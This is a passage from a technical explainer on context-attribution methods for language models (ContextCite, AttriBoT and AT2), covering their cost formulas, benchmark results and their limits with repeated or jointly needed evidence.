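| TyDi QA | 0.768 | 0.90 | 0.985 |
| Natural Questions | 0.368 | 0.81 | 0.955 |

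In the example with the lowest correlation, the logit varied by only about 3 across all the removals, compared with 80 or more in some other examples. The context barely affected that answer, so there was little variation for the linear model to predict. This doesn't explain the second-lowest correlation, 0.465, because the logit in that example varied by more than 30.

### Answering again from the top-scoring passages

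Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten the context. Llama-3-8B first answered a question from the full context, ContextCite scored the sentences with 256 forward passes, and the model then answered again from a shorter context based on the $k$ highest-scoring sentences. This context consisted of just those sentences for Natural Questions, and of every document that contained one of them for HotpotQA.

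The table shows the change in F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. Each dataset contributed 1,000 examples.

| Sentences selected | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3% | not tested |
| 2 | +2.7% | not tested |
| 4 | +3.1% | −0.4% |
| 8 | +1.3% | +0.6% |
| 16 | −0.0% | +1.2% |
| 32 | not tested | +1.3% |
| 64 | not tested | +0.6% |
| 128 | not tested | −0.1% |

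Selecting only one sentence probably hurt performance on HotpotQA because its questions require information from more than one document. According to the paper's caption, results improve with 2 to 16 sentences on HotpotQA and with 8 to 128 on Natural Questions, but the paper's figures show no gain at the upper end of either range.

Keeping only the selected passages can help even though those passages led to the original answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. If the model relied on the wrong passages, the shorter context still contains them and the error remains. If it relied on the right passages but was distracted by irrelevant text, removing that text can improve the answer. The gains suggest that this second kind of error is fairly common.

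The practical case for shortening the context this way is weak, however. The gains are small for 256 extra forward passes and a second answer. The experiment compared the shortened context only with the full one, so it doesn't show that ContextCite selects better passages than a similarity search, which needs little compute. The paper also uses the scores to check generated statements and to find planted text.

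### Repeated evidence

The release-date example shows how ContextCite handles interchangeable passages. Any one of the five pages raises the probability of the date from 0.1 to 0.9. On the logit scale, this is a rise of 4.39, from −2.197 to 2.197.

A page makes a difference only when the other four are absent, which happens in one removal out of 16. Without the LASSO penalty, its weight would approach 4.39 ÷ 16, or about 0.27, as the number of removals grows. This is better than the zero that leave-one-out gives, but the five weights add up to only 1.37, less than a third of the full effect. The penalty shrinks them further, and reduces small weights proportionally more than large ones.

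The fitted model is also wrong when no pages are present, which is the case that matters most. The unpenalized model would predict a probability of 0.80 for the date, but the true probability is 0.1.

Having few removals makes this worse. All five pages are absent in one removal out of 32 on average, so 32 removals show the effect about once. There is a 36% chance that they never show it, in which case every run gives 0.9 and every weight is zero. If the effect appears once, about half of the unrelated sentences are also missing from that run, and the fit cannot reliably distinguish them from the five pages using one low reading. With 256 removals, the effect would appear about eight times.

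The general pattern depends on the number of copies:

| Copies of the passage | Weight of each | Sum of the weights | Expected number of removals without any copy, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 16 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 4.39 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 3.30 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 1.37 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

ContextCite thus copes with one duplicate, but with more copies the scores soon approach the zeros that leave-one-out gives.

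Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Fact, Many Places*, using six-page extracts from long PDF documents. They ran ContextCite with a 4-billion-parameter model and 128 removals of text blocks. When a fact appeared only once, the block containing it had an average rank of 2.7. When the fact also appeared elsewhere, the annotated block had an average rank of 13.0 and a score about a third as high. The combined score of all the copies was about the same as the score of a single block without copies, as the table predicts for two copies. The rankings were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 removals, so the researchers reported averages and drew no conclusions about individual cases.

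Such repetition is common. Yuan and colleagues found a copy of a required fact outside the annotated evidence for 19.5% of the questions in their main sample of long documents, and for 54% in a smaller pool of questions about financial reports. A language model did the annotation, and a human review of 60 questions suggested that it had missed some copies and that the overall rate is about a third.

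Splitting the score among copies is not in itself a mistake because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, if two places state the same fact, removing either or both can't reveal which one the model used. But an evaluator often wants to know whether the answer depended on the fact at all. Treating all the copies as one passage would answer this, since a single coin toss would then keep or remove all five pages together, and their joint weight would be 4.39. The copies are hard to find, though. Yuan and colleagues built an automatic detector that found only about 55% of the pages with copies, and about a third of the pages it flagged had none.

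### Other effects that do not add up

Passages that the model needs together cause the opposite problem. In the example about who is taller, each of the two passages matters only when the other is present, so each gets a weight of 2.20. The sum is correct and both passages stand out. But if an answer needed five sentences together, a random removal would keep all five only one time in 32, and each weight would again be about 0.27. Leave-one-out would give each sentence the full effect, so it works better for answers that combine many passages.

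Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried ContextCite with single words as passages on DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic. It still matched or beat the baselines, but its LDS was lower than with sentences. They suggest this is because a statement may depend on many separate words, which makes the weights less sparse, and because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

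Broken references between sentences also cause more problems here than in leave-one-out. The paper gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If each sentence is removed with probability one half, one in eight random removals deletes only the second of these three sentences, which makes "He" refer to John. Leave-one-out does this in only one pass.

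According to the paper's appendix, linearity may fail when many passages contain the same information. The appendix suggests setting aside a few removals and checking how well the fitted model predicts them. This check is sensible in general but weakest for repeated evidence. A few extra removals would probably not include one that deletes all five release-date pages, so the check would not test the case that the model gets wrong. Deleting all the passages suspected of stating the same fact would be a more direct test.

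The appendix also notes that a supporting passage can score low because the model had already learned the fact, or because the statement follows from an earlier part of the answer. Such scores can be hard to interpret. In one published example, Llama-3-8B stated that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party. The highest-scoring sentence describes him as the first premier of New South Wales from that party, yet it scored only 0.039, a 4% increase in the odds of the answer. The model may have learned the fact in training or picked it up from other mentions of the Liberals in the article, and the score is consistent with both explanations.

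Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, object that surrogate methods lack formal guarantees of accuracy and can fail when parts of the context interact. The theorem behind the $O(k \log d)$ argument does offer a guarantee, but only if the model's behaviour is close to sparse and linear. Liaw and colleagues propose an algorithm with proven error bounds, and the number of model evaluations it needs for a given error does not grow with the length of the context. This algorithm also relies on an assumption, that the effects of interactions shrink rapidly as more parts of the context are involved, and they tested it on a model with only 1 billion parameters. It estimates leave-one-out effects, so even a perfect estimate would give interchangeable passages a score of zero.

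A ContextCite model is fitted to one answer and its context, and it can score only the passages in that context, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues note in their later paper, *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Each new question therefore needs a new set of removals, even if the evaluator has already analysed similar questions.

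## AttriBoT: leave-one-out scores for a 70-billion-parameter model at lower cost

With a large model and a long context, leave-one-out can take hundreds of times as much computation as reading the prompt. AttriBoT, which Liu and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, uses less computation to approximate the leave-one-out scores of one particular model, the target model. ContextCite, by contrast, defines a new kind of score. AttriBoT has four ways to save computation, which an evaluator can use separately or together.

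### Why the cost grows with the square of the number of passages

A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, one multiplication and one addition. This rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Each of the $n$ removals leaves $n-1$ passages of $T$ tokens to read, which gives the total mentioned earlier for a model with $P$ parameters:

$$2PTn(n-1)$$

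One factor of $n$ comes from the number of passes and the other from their length. Liu and colleagues skip the pass over the full context because the target model already completed that pass when it generated the answer.

A 70-billion-parameter model with a context of 200 passages of 50 tokens each must read 9,950 tokens for each removal, or 1.99 million tokens for all 200. At 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, this takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. Nvidia's A100, the chip that Liu and colleagues used, can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per second, so one chip would need at least 15 minutes.

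Doubling the number of passages quadruples the compute only if the context also doubles in length. Splitting the original 10,000 tokens into 400 shorter passages only doubles the compute, because it doubles the number of forward passes without making each one longer.

### Reusing cached keys and values

In each attention layer, a transformer computes a key and a value for every token. The key helps determine how much weight later tokens give to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. Both depend only on the token and the text before it, so two prompts that begin with the same text have the same keys and values for that text.

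Removing passage $i$ leaves the $i-1$ passages before it unchanged. The evaluator can store their keys and values during the pass over the full context, and then recompute only the $n-i$ passages after the gap:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2PT(n-i) = PTn(n-1)$$

This is half the original cost, or 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations in the example. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors.

Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6, below the formula's 2. Part of the difference is probably because the formula leaves out the question and the answer, which the model has to process again on every pass because they follow the context in the paper's prompts.

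*Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) reports much larger savings. Reusing the stored keys and values of a whole, unchanged context takes 8.6 to 49.7 times less computation than reading the context again. Leave-one-out cannot save as much because each removal changes the keys and values of all the text after it.

### Scoring groups before their members

The evaluator can also remove whole paragraphs before looking at sentences. AttriBoT scores each group of passages by removing it from the full context, then keeps the fraction $\beta$ of the groups with the highest scores. It joins these groups into a shorter context and removes their members one at a time. If each group has $H$ passages, the total cost is

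$$2PTn\left(\left(\beta^2 + \frac{1}{H}\right)n - \beta - 1\right)$$

With groups of ten and $\beta = 0.1$, the example has 20 groups, and AttriBoT keeps two. Scoring the groups takes 20 passes over 190 passages, or 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations. Scoring the 20 remaining passages takes 20 passes over 19 passages, or 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations. The total is 2.9 × 10¹⁶, about 9.5 times less than exact leave-one-out. Scoring the groups takes most of the computation, so keeping fewer groups would save little more.

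This works if removing a group lowers the log-probability by about the sum of its members' separate scores. Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA and found a correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores. However, a few paragraphs with very large effects can produce a high correlation even if the two values match poorly for the others.

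The assumption can fail without doing much harm. If two sentences in a paragraph state the same fact, their separate scores add up to about zero, but removing the paragraph has a large effect. If the model needs both sentences together, their scores add up to about twice the effect of removing the paragraph. The paragraph scores high in both cases, so AttriBoT keeps it. The failure is more harmful when a fact appears in several paragraphs, because removing any one of them then has little effect and AttriBoT may discard them all.

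Grouping also weakens one advantage of exact leave-one-out, which can score every sentence of an answer from the same passes. Different sentences may depend on different groups, so each may need its own shortened context and second round of removals.

### Substituting a smaller model

The third way to reduce computation is to score with a smaller proxy model. The target model generates the answer, and the evaluator measures the probability that the proxy assigns to that answer after each removal. If the proxy has $P'$ parameters, computation falls by a factor of $P/P'$. Replacing 70 billion parameters with 8 billion reduces it by a factor of 8.75, so the example takes 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. A proxy with 1 billion parameters reduces it by a factor of 70.

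The proxy only has to assign the answer a lower probability when the passages that influence the target model are missing, even if it could not produce the answer itself. On HotpotQA, sentence scores from the 70B model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.88 with those from the 1B model.

These proxies are from the same family as the target and have a similar design and training data. Liu and colleagues also tried proxies from other families, such as Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B for the Llama target, and got somewhat worse results.

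Proxy scores can be misleading when the two models learned different facts in training. Suppose the 70B model learned a television series' release date and the 1B model did not. If only one page in the context gives the date, removing that page barely changes the date's probability under the large model but makes it very unlikely under the small one. The proxy would then give the page a high score, although the large model would have given the same answer without it. Proxy scores are therefore a risky way to check whether the large model's answer came from its training.

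Researchers can also use proxies when the target model is available only through an online service. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, used them to study GPT-4.1 as an agent that takes actions such as cancelling a reservation. They gave three open models, each with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the record of the agent's work and 1,041 questions about the source of an action or one of its details.

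| Proxy model | Leave-one-out ranks the annotated source first | Gradient method ranks it first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 45% | 38% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 32% | 57% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 34% | 54% |

The paper's own gradient method estimates the model's sensitivity to all the tokens at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass, which works back from the output to the input. It took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per question, while leave-one-out needed about 41 forward passes and took 9.6 to 12.9 seconds. The comparison favours the gradient method because that method takes the auditor's question into account, whereas leave-one-out scored only the action.

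These results do not show that a proxy can recover what influenced the acting model. In a separate test with Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, two Granite models found the annotated sources better than Qwen3.5-9B did as its own proxy, although they were much less likely to choose the same actions as the agent. The annotations mark the step a careful reader would regard as the source, and another model can be better at finding that step. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues distinguish their task from finding causes inside the acting model.

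### Pruning with the small model before using the large one

The fourth method uses the proxy only to narrow the field. It scores every passage, and the evaluator keeps the fraction $\alpha$ with the highest scores. The target model then performs leave-one-out on this shorter context. The cost is

$$2PTn\left(\left(\alpha^2 + \frac{P'}{P}\right)n - \alpha - \frac{P'}{P}\right)$$

If the 8B proxy keeps 20 of the 200 passages, the total is 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, about 8% more than using the proxy alone. The final scores then come from the target model, but it cannot recover passages that the proxy wrongly dropped. On HotpotQA, where contexts averaged about 41 sentences, the 8B proxy's top ten included 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores under the 70B model. This result is in some tension with the paper's advice that keeping three to five sentences or paragraphs is generally enough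 for question answering.

The cost formulas agree with the derivations in the paper's appendix, apart from two slips in the section on pruning. One line has $\beta$ instead of $\alpha$, and the appendix first gives the saving for very long contexts as $P$, then correctly as $P/P'$.

### Combining the savings

The table shows the cost of each method for the same 200 passages.

| Method | Operations | Saving |
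|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| Cached keys and values | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2 |
| Groups of ten, keeping a tenth | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ | 9.5 |
| 8B proxy | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 8.75 |
| Pruning with the 8B proxy, keeping a tenth | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 8.1 |

Caching, grouping and the proxy reduce different parts of the computation, so their reductions multiply to a factor of about 167. The actual reduction is slightly smaller because the proxy did not generate the answer and has to make its own pass over the full context. That pass adds little to exact leave-one-out, but here it is almost a tenth of the remaining computation. With that pass and another over the shortened context, the total is about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, a reduction by a factor of about 150. The A100 could do this in about six seconds at full speed.

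Liu and colleagues report that combining the methods can make attribution more than 300 times faster. Their test contexts had only about three to five passages per group, for which the formulas give a speedup of less than 100 times with an 8B proxy. The 300-fold figure therefore probably depends on a smaller proxy, and the 0.94 correlation probably comes from a different setup.

AttriBoT also reports that attribution can be 30 times faster than generating the answer. Exact leave-one-out over 40 sentences takes about 40 times as much computation as processing the prompt once, so a 300-fold reduction makes it take less computation than a single pass over the prompt. Generating the answer requires that pass and then a further step for every token.

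### How closely the approximations match exact scores

The main tests used Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as target models on three datasets. These included SQuAD 2.0, which has questions about Wikipedia articles, and QASPER, which has questions about scientific papers.

| Dataset | Examples | Type of passage | Average passages | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 1,000 | Sentence | 50.1 | 1,592 |
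| HotpotQA | 1,000 | Sentence | 41.2 | 1,249 |
| QASPER | 998 | Paragraph | 38.2 | 4,116 |

Liu and colleagues needed exact scores for comparison, which limited context length. They cut the Wikipedia articles to ten paragraphs and excluded scientific papers with 60 or more paragraphs. The tests therefore cover fairly short contexts, where approximation is least needed.

For each example, the AttriBoT paper first identifies the passages with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores. It uses a statistical test to check whether the most extreme score is too far from the average to be explained by ordinary variation. If so, the paper marks that passage as an outlier, sets it aside and repeats the test on the rest.

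They then ranked all the passages by their approximate scores and calculated the average precision. Suppose there are two outliers, and the approximation ranks them first and fourth. The precision at the first outlier is 1, because the only passage ranked so far is an outlier. The precision at the second is 0.5, because two of the top four passages are outliers. The average precision is the mean of these two values, 0.75. The mean average precision is the mean of the average precisions for all examples.

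With Llama 70B, AttriBoT had a better trade-off between precision and computing time than ContextCite, gradient norms, sentence similarity and attention weights on all three datasets. The attention method scores each passage by summing the attention weights on its tokens across all heads and layers. With Qwen 72B, AttriBoT had a better trade-off than every method except attention weights, whose precision was about ten points higher than with Llama.

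According to the paper, AttriBoT matched ContextCite's precision with orders of magnitude less compute. But the test measures agreement with leave-one-out, whereas ContextCite estimates a passage's average effect when about half the others are missing. The result shows that AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less compute, not that it measures influence better in general.

Mean average precision, like the top-k log-probability drop and the LDS, depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show whether the approximate scores are the right size.

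### Repeated evidence

This test's main limitation is that it treats leave-one-out as the truth. In the release-date example, an approximation that scores all five pages zero agrees perfectly with exact leave-one-out, while one that detects their joint influence can lose precision. Trinh and colleagues later tested AttriBoT by whether the model still answered correctly, which avoids this problem.

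Grouping does not solve the problem. If all five pages are in one group, removing the group lowers the probability of the date from 0.9 to 0.1, a log-probability drop of 2.20. AttriBoT would keep the group, but then remove its pages one at a time and score each one zero. Wang and colleagues use a different kind of group search to find planted text.

Pruning can sometimes reveal a duplicate incidentally. If it discards four of the five pages, the model has no other source for the date when the evaluator removes the fifth, so that page scores 2.20. The high score shows where the answer could have come from, but the test would count it as an error because the exact score is zero.

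Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the context before using AttriBoT. Exact copies are easy to remove, but Yuan and colleagues' detector missed many pages that repeated a fact.

### Agreement with human-marked evidence

Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with HotpotQA's human annotations of the sentences needed to answer each question. At a 300-fold speedup, AttriBoT's mean average precision against these annotations was only about 10% lower than that of exact leave-one-out. Its agreement with the target model's own scores fell by more.

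This is useful for a developer who mainly wants to show readers the relevant evidence. A small model can often identify that evidence even if removing text affects its output somewhat differently from the large model's. But the annotators marked the sentences that support an answer, whether or not those sentences influenced the 70B model. If the 70B model could answer without the context, a proxy that needed the context could match the annotations better than the 70B model's exact scores do, while giving a worse account of what influenced the 70B model.

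### Contexts of 100,000 tokens and more

The cost formulas leave out part of the work of attention. Each token attends to the text before it, so the total number of token pairs grows with the square of the context's length. For a model with $\ell$ layers and width $d$, where the width is the number of values that represent each token, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives the full cost per token in a context of $L$ tokens as about

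$$2P + 2\ell dL$$

*CWM* (2025), a report on a model for generating code, derives an attention cost that agrees with this formula.

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so the attention term adds only about 9% to the cost in the 10,000-token example. It equals the first term at about 107,000 tokens. As the context grows further, the cost of each pass becomes nearly proportional to the square of the context length, and the total cost of leave-one-out becomes nearly proportional to the cube of the number of passages.

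With 2,000 passages of 50 tokens each, exact leave-one-out would take about 5.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or two days on one A100 at full speed. The simple formula gives about half that.

Two of the savings also shrink at 100,000 tokens. Caching avoids half of the non-attention computation but only a third of the attention computation, because the later tokens, which the model recomputes most often, attend to the most text. Its saving falls to a factor of about 1.7. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so its attention term is only five times smaller than the 70B model's, and the saving from using it as a proxy falls from a factor of 8.75 to about 6.4. Grouping still saves almost a factor of ten because it reduces the number of long passes.

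Memory is also a constraint. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* reports a cache size of about 0.148 megabytes per token for a model with 36 layers. At the same size per layer, a model with 80 layers would need about 33 gigabytes to cache 100,000 tokens, in addition to the memory for its parameters.

In *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts*, Dürrmeier and Lerner (2026) tested contexts of up to one million tokens and confirmed that attention takes most of the running time at these lengths. However, they measured the generation of new tokens, while most of the running time in leave-one-out goes to processing existing text.

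Gradient methods avoid repeated removals but can still require a lot of computation. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes its full method as computationally demanding even for inputs of 2,048 tokens, taking 1,230 seconds per thousand examples. Splitting the input into overlapping windows reduced this to 690 seconds, with some loss of accuracy. *DeltaTrace* (2026) works backwards through the model, and the extra memory it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text. On Qwen3-8B, it recovered more of the evidence than the methods it was compared with in six tests that hide relevant information in a longer text.

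The sketching algorithm of Liaw and colleagues could in theory help most with very large numbers of passages. It treats removal as a scale from 0 to 1, along which a passage gradually receives less attention. The gradient measures how a small move along this scale changes the answer's log-probability, for all passages at once. Complete removal may have a quite different effect, so the algorithm estimates corrections by changing many passages together in random directions. It then removes, one at a time, the passages with the largest estimated errors and measures the effect of each exactly.

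The number of model evaluations needed for an error of size $\varepsilon$ grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of passages. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. But each evaluation must process the whole context and calculate gradients, so the total computation still grows with context length. Their experiment had only 12 short paragraphs, and they acknowledge that removing each one in turn may be faster at that size.

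## AT2: learning which attention heads show influence

ContextCite and AttriBoT both rerun a model on altered versions of the context for every new answer. AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, does this only during training. Afterwards, it scores passages using the attention weights that the model already computes when generating an answer.

### Averaging the weights over all heads

When a transformer processes token $t$, each attention head compares that token's query, a list of $m$ numbers, with the keys of all the tokens so far. It turns the results into weights that are never negative and add up to 1:

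$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{m})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{m})}$$

The head then averages the tokens' values using these weights. If the token "1987" in passage A has a weight of 0.6, its value makes up 60% of the average that the head passes on.

If every head gave a passage zero weight at every later token, the effect would be the same as masking the passage. Attention weights might therefore serve as attribution scores. The simplest method adds up the weights on a passage's tokens, then averages the total over the answer's tokens and all heads. This requires no extra forward passes.

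However, the average counts every head equally. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, and many of them have little to do with finding facts. An attention weight also measures how much of a token's value a head takes, but not what the value contains. Above the first layer, values include information from earlier tokens, so a high weight on the full stop of passage B may carry information from passage A.

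### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights mostly fail to explain a model's predictions. They found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of each word's importance, and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) disputed the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text without changing the part of the model that calculates them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that a classifier reduces a film review to one number, and many sets of weights can lead to the same number. The original weights may still be one valid explanation among several.

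Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but the new weights differed less from the originals than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the originals, Wiegreffe and Pinter used each set to guide a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this classifier had an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.700 with the new ones and 0.863 with equal weights on every word. On one of the four datasets, hospital records of patients with anemia, the new weights did just as well as the originals.

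Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the other finding, that attention correlates only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores. This finding is the more important one for context attribution, because a passage's influence is the effect of removing it. But the evidence on both sides comes mainly from classifiers with a single attention layer, built on LSTMs, an older type of network. In a language model with a thousand heads, some could track influence even if most do not.

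In the ContextCite benchmark of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, averaged attention worked well on Llama-3-8B but badly on Phi-3-mini. An evaluator cannot tell how well it will work on a new model without running removal tests.

### One coefficient per head

AT2 uses removal tests to learn which heads to rely on. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini lists the distances of three field goals in a football game as 27, 21 and 25 yards. Head 4 of layer 19 gives high weights to these numbers in the context, while two other heads give high weights to apparently unrelated text. Averaging the weights across all heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

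For each head $h$ in layer $\ell$, AT2 adds up the weights on the tokens of passage $s$ and averages over the tokens of the answer $R$:

$$a_{\ell h}(s) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j=1}^{|R|}\sum_{i \in s}\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{j,i}$$

Here $\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{j,i}$ is the weight on context token $i$ when the model generates answer token $j$. AT2 then multiplies each head's total by a learned coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and adds up the results:

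$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

If all the coefficients are equal, this ranks passages exactly as averaged attention does.

Suppose the model in the bridge example has only two heads. Head 1 mostly attends to passage A, which led to the answer "1987", and head 2 mostly attends to passage C, which is about the tolls. The remaining tenth of each head's weight goes to the question and the answer.

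| | Passage A | Passage B | Passage C | Passage D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Head 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Average of both heads | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0.425 | 0.075 |
| AT2 with coefficients 2 and 0.1 | 1.205 | 0.205 | 0.275 | 0.205 |

The average ranks the toll passage first. With a large coefficient for head 1 and a small one for head 2, AT2 ranks passage A first.

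Unlike ContextCite's weights, which belong to the passages of one context, AT2's coefficients belong to heads, which are the same for every document.

### Training on random removals

To learn the coefficients, AT2 needs a set of training examples, each with a context, a question and the model's own answer. For each example, it makes 32 random removals and measures the logit $y_j$ of the answer's probability after each one, as ContextCite does. It predicts the effect of a removal by adding up the scores of the passages that remain:

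$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_i \tau(s_i)\,v_{ji}$$

where $v_{ji}$ is 1 if removal $j$ kept passage $i$ and 0 otherwise. Training makes these predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the measurements. For $N$ examples, the loss to minimize is the average negative Pearson correlation:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_j(\hat{y}_j-\bar{\hat{y}})(y_j-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_j(\hat{y}_j-\bar{\hat{y}})^2\,\sum_j(y_j-\bar{y})^2}}$$

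Bars mark averages, and the sums over $j$ cover the 32 removals of example $e$.

On the four removals listed earlier for the bridge question, the averaged attention scores have a correlation of −0.99 with the measured logits, because they predict that the answer is more likely without passage A. The AT2 scores have a correlation of 0.99.

The correlation does not change if all the predictions are multiplied by ten. This is useful in training because logits vary far more for some answers than for others, and the answers that vary most would probably dominate a loss based on squared errors. But it also means that training does not make the size of a score match the size of an effect. AT2 can rank the passages behind one answer without showing whether any of them mattered much. A model asked for the capital of Germany may attend strongly to "Berlin" in a document even though it would have given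 the same answer without the document.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 with individual tokens as passages and masked each one with probability one half, which leaves fragments quite unlike normal text. The coefficients still worked well when the researchers later used them to score whole sentences.

### Results on two models

The tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets: CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions, and MS MARCO, which pairs Bing queries with text from web pages. The measures were the top-k log-probability drop at $k = 5$ and the LDS.

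AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and the gradient baseline. It performed about as well as ContextCite did with many removals, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did poorly. The LDS results deserve the same caution as ContextCite's, since AT2 also learns from random removals.

The largest learned coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers on Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across layers on Llama-3.1-8B. This might help explain why averaging works better on Llama, since an average over all layers dilutes a signal found in only some of them. The difference also means that each model needs its own coefficients.

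A developer may not have training examples that resemble the questions users will ask. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore also trained AT2 on Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions. It did about as well as when trained on examples from each test dataset. The transfer is less demanding than it may seem, because they used only the Dolly examples that come with a context, which ask for summaries, extracted information or answers to questions, much like the test datasets. The prompts had at most 10,000 characters, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well AT2 would score very long contexts after training on short ones.

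### Tracing an answer to the model's reasoning

Reasoning models generate intermediate text, often called thoughts, before they answer. AT2 can treat the sentences of this text as passages and score how much each one influenced the final answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B with DROP and with Global Opinions QA, a collection of survey questions about world affairs. AT2 again beat the two baselines and did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each answer. It also transferred to these datasets when trained on AGIEval, a general set of exam-style problems in law, logic and mathematics.

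In one example, the model answers a survey question about how important it is that religious minorities can practise their religion freely. Its answer is that this fosters "social harmony, economic diversity, and political stability". AT2 gives high scores to places near the end of the model's reasoning where the same three phrases appear.

This correctly shows where the wording came from, but may not show why the model reached its conclusion. Removal tests miss indirect influence here too, so an early step can score low even if it led to all the later ones. The high scores may therefore identify the last draft of the answer rather than the steps that determined it.

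### Shortening the context

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also repeated the ContextCite experiment in which a model answers a question again using only the highest-scoring passages. They used 4,000 HotpotQA questions, each with two relevant documents among several distractors. Selecting passages with AT2 improved the F1 of the answers more than selecting them with averaged attention or with ContextCite using 32 removals.

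The case for shortening contexts is stronger with AT2 than with ContextCite because AT2's scoring takes less than one forward pass, although the model still has to generate a second answer. The researchers trained this version of AT2 on HotpotQA itself and did not compare it with a similarity search.

### When training pays for itself

The training set had 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which takes 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite with 32 removals uses as many passes after 2,000 answers. AT2 does not score new answers entirely for free, but the difference is small. If it uses half a pass for each answer, the two methods break even when

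$$64{,}000 + 0.5n = 32n$$

which gives $n \approx 2{,}032$. The number depends heavily on the alternative:

| Alternative method | Forward passes per answer | Answers before AT2 is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 32 removals | 32 | 2,032 |
| Leave-one-out, 100 passages | 101 | 637 |
| ContextCite, 256 removals | 256 | 250 |

These figures are based on forward passes of equal length. ContextCite deletes about half the context each time, so its 32 passes process roughly as many tokens as 16 full ones. If AT2's training passes process the full text, its total computation would match ContextCite's after about 4,100 answers. Training on shorter contexts than those the system later uses would lower that number. AttriBoT took about as much computation as 1.3 full passes in the earlier example with 200 passages, and at that rate AT2 would need some 80,000 answers to match its total.

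A busy search service could handle that many questions in a day, but a researcher examining a few hundred answers would do better with ContextCite or AttriBoT. A developer who changes models also has to train AT2 again.

In timings of Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, AT2 took less than half as long as one forward pass and less than an eighth as long as one backward pass. These times include recalculating the attention weights, which is often necessary because fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, never store them all. For a context of 10,000 tokens, the weights of 1,024 heads would take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. AT2 needs only the weights from the answer's tokens, which take up about one gigabyte for a fifty-token answer. It can calculate these from the model's saved internal states without repeating the rest of the forward pass.

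### What attention weights miss

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe two limitations of using attention weights in this way. AT2 gives each passage a separate score, so it cannot represent cases where passages matter only in combination. Attention also contributes to the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one the model generates. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to text relevant to both. When it generates "cat", the text relevant to "dog" may still get a high score.

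It is less clear how well AT2 handles repeated evidence. In the release-date example, if the heads with large coefficients attend to the date on each page, AT2 could give all five pages high scores, unlike leave-one-out. But a model might attend to only one page, and AT2 would then miss the other four.

### Heads that retrieve evidence
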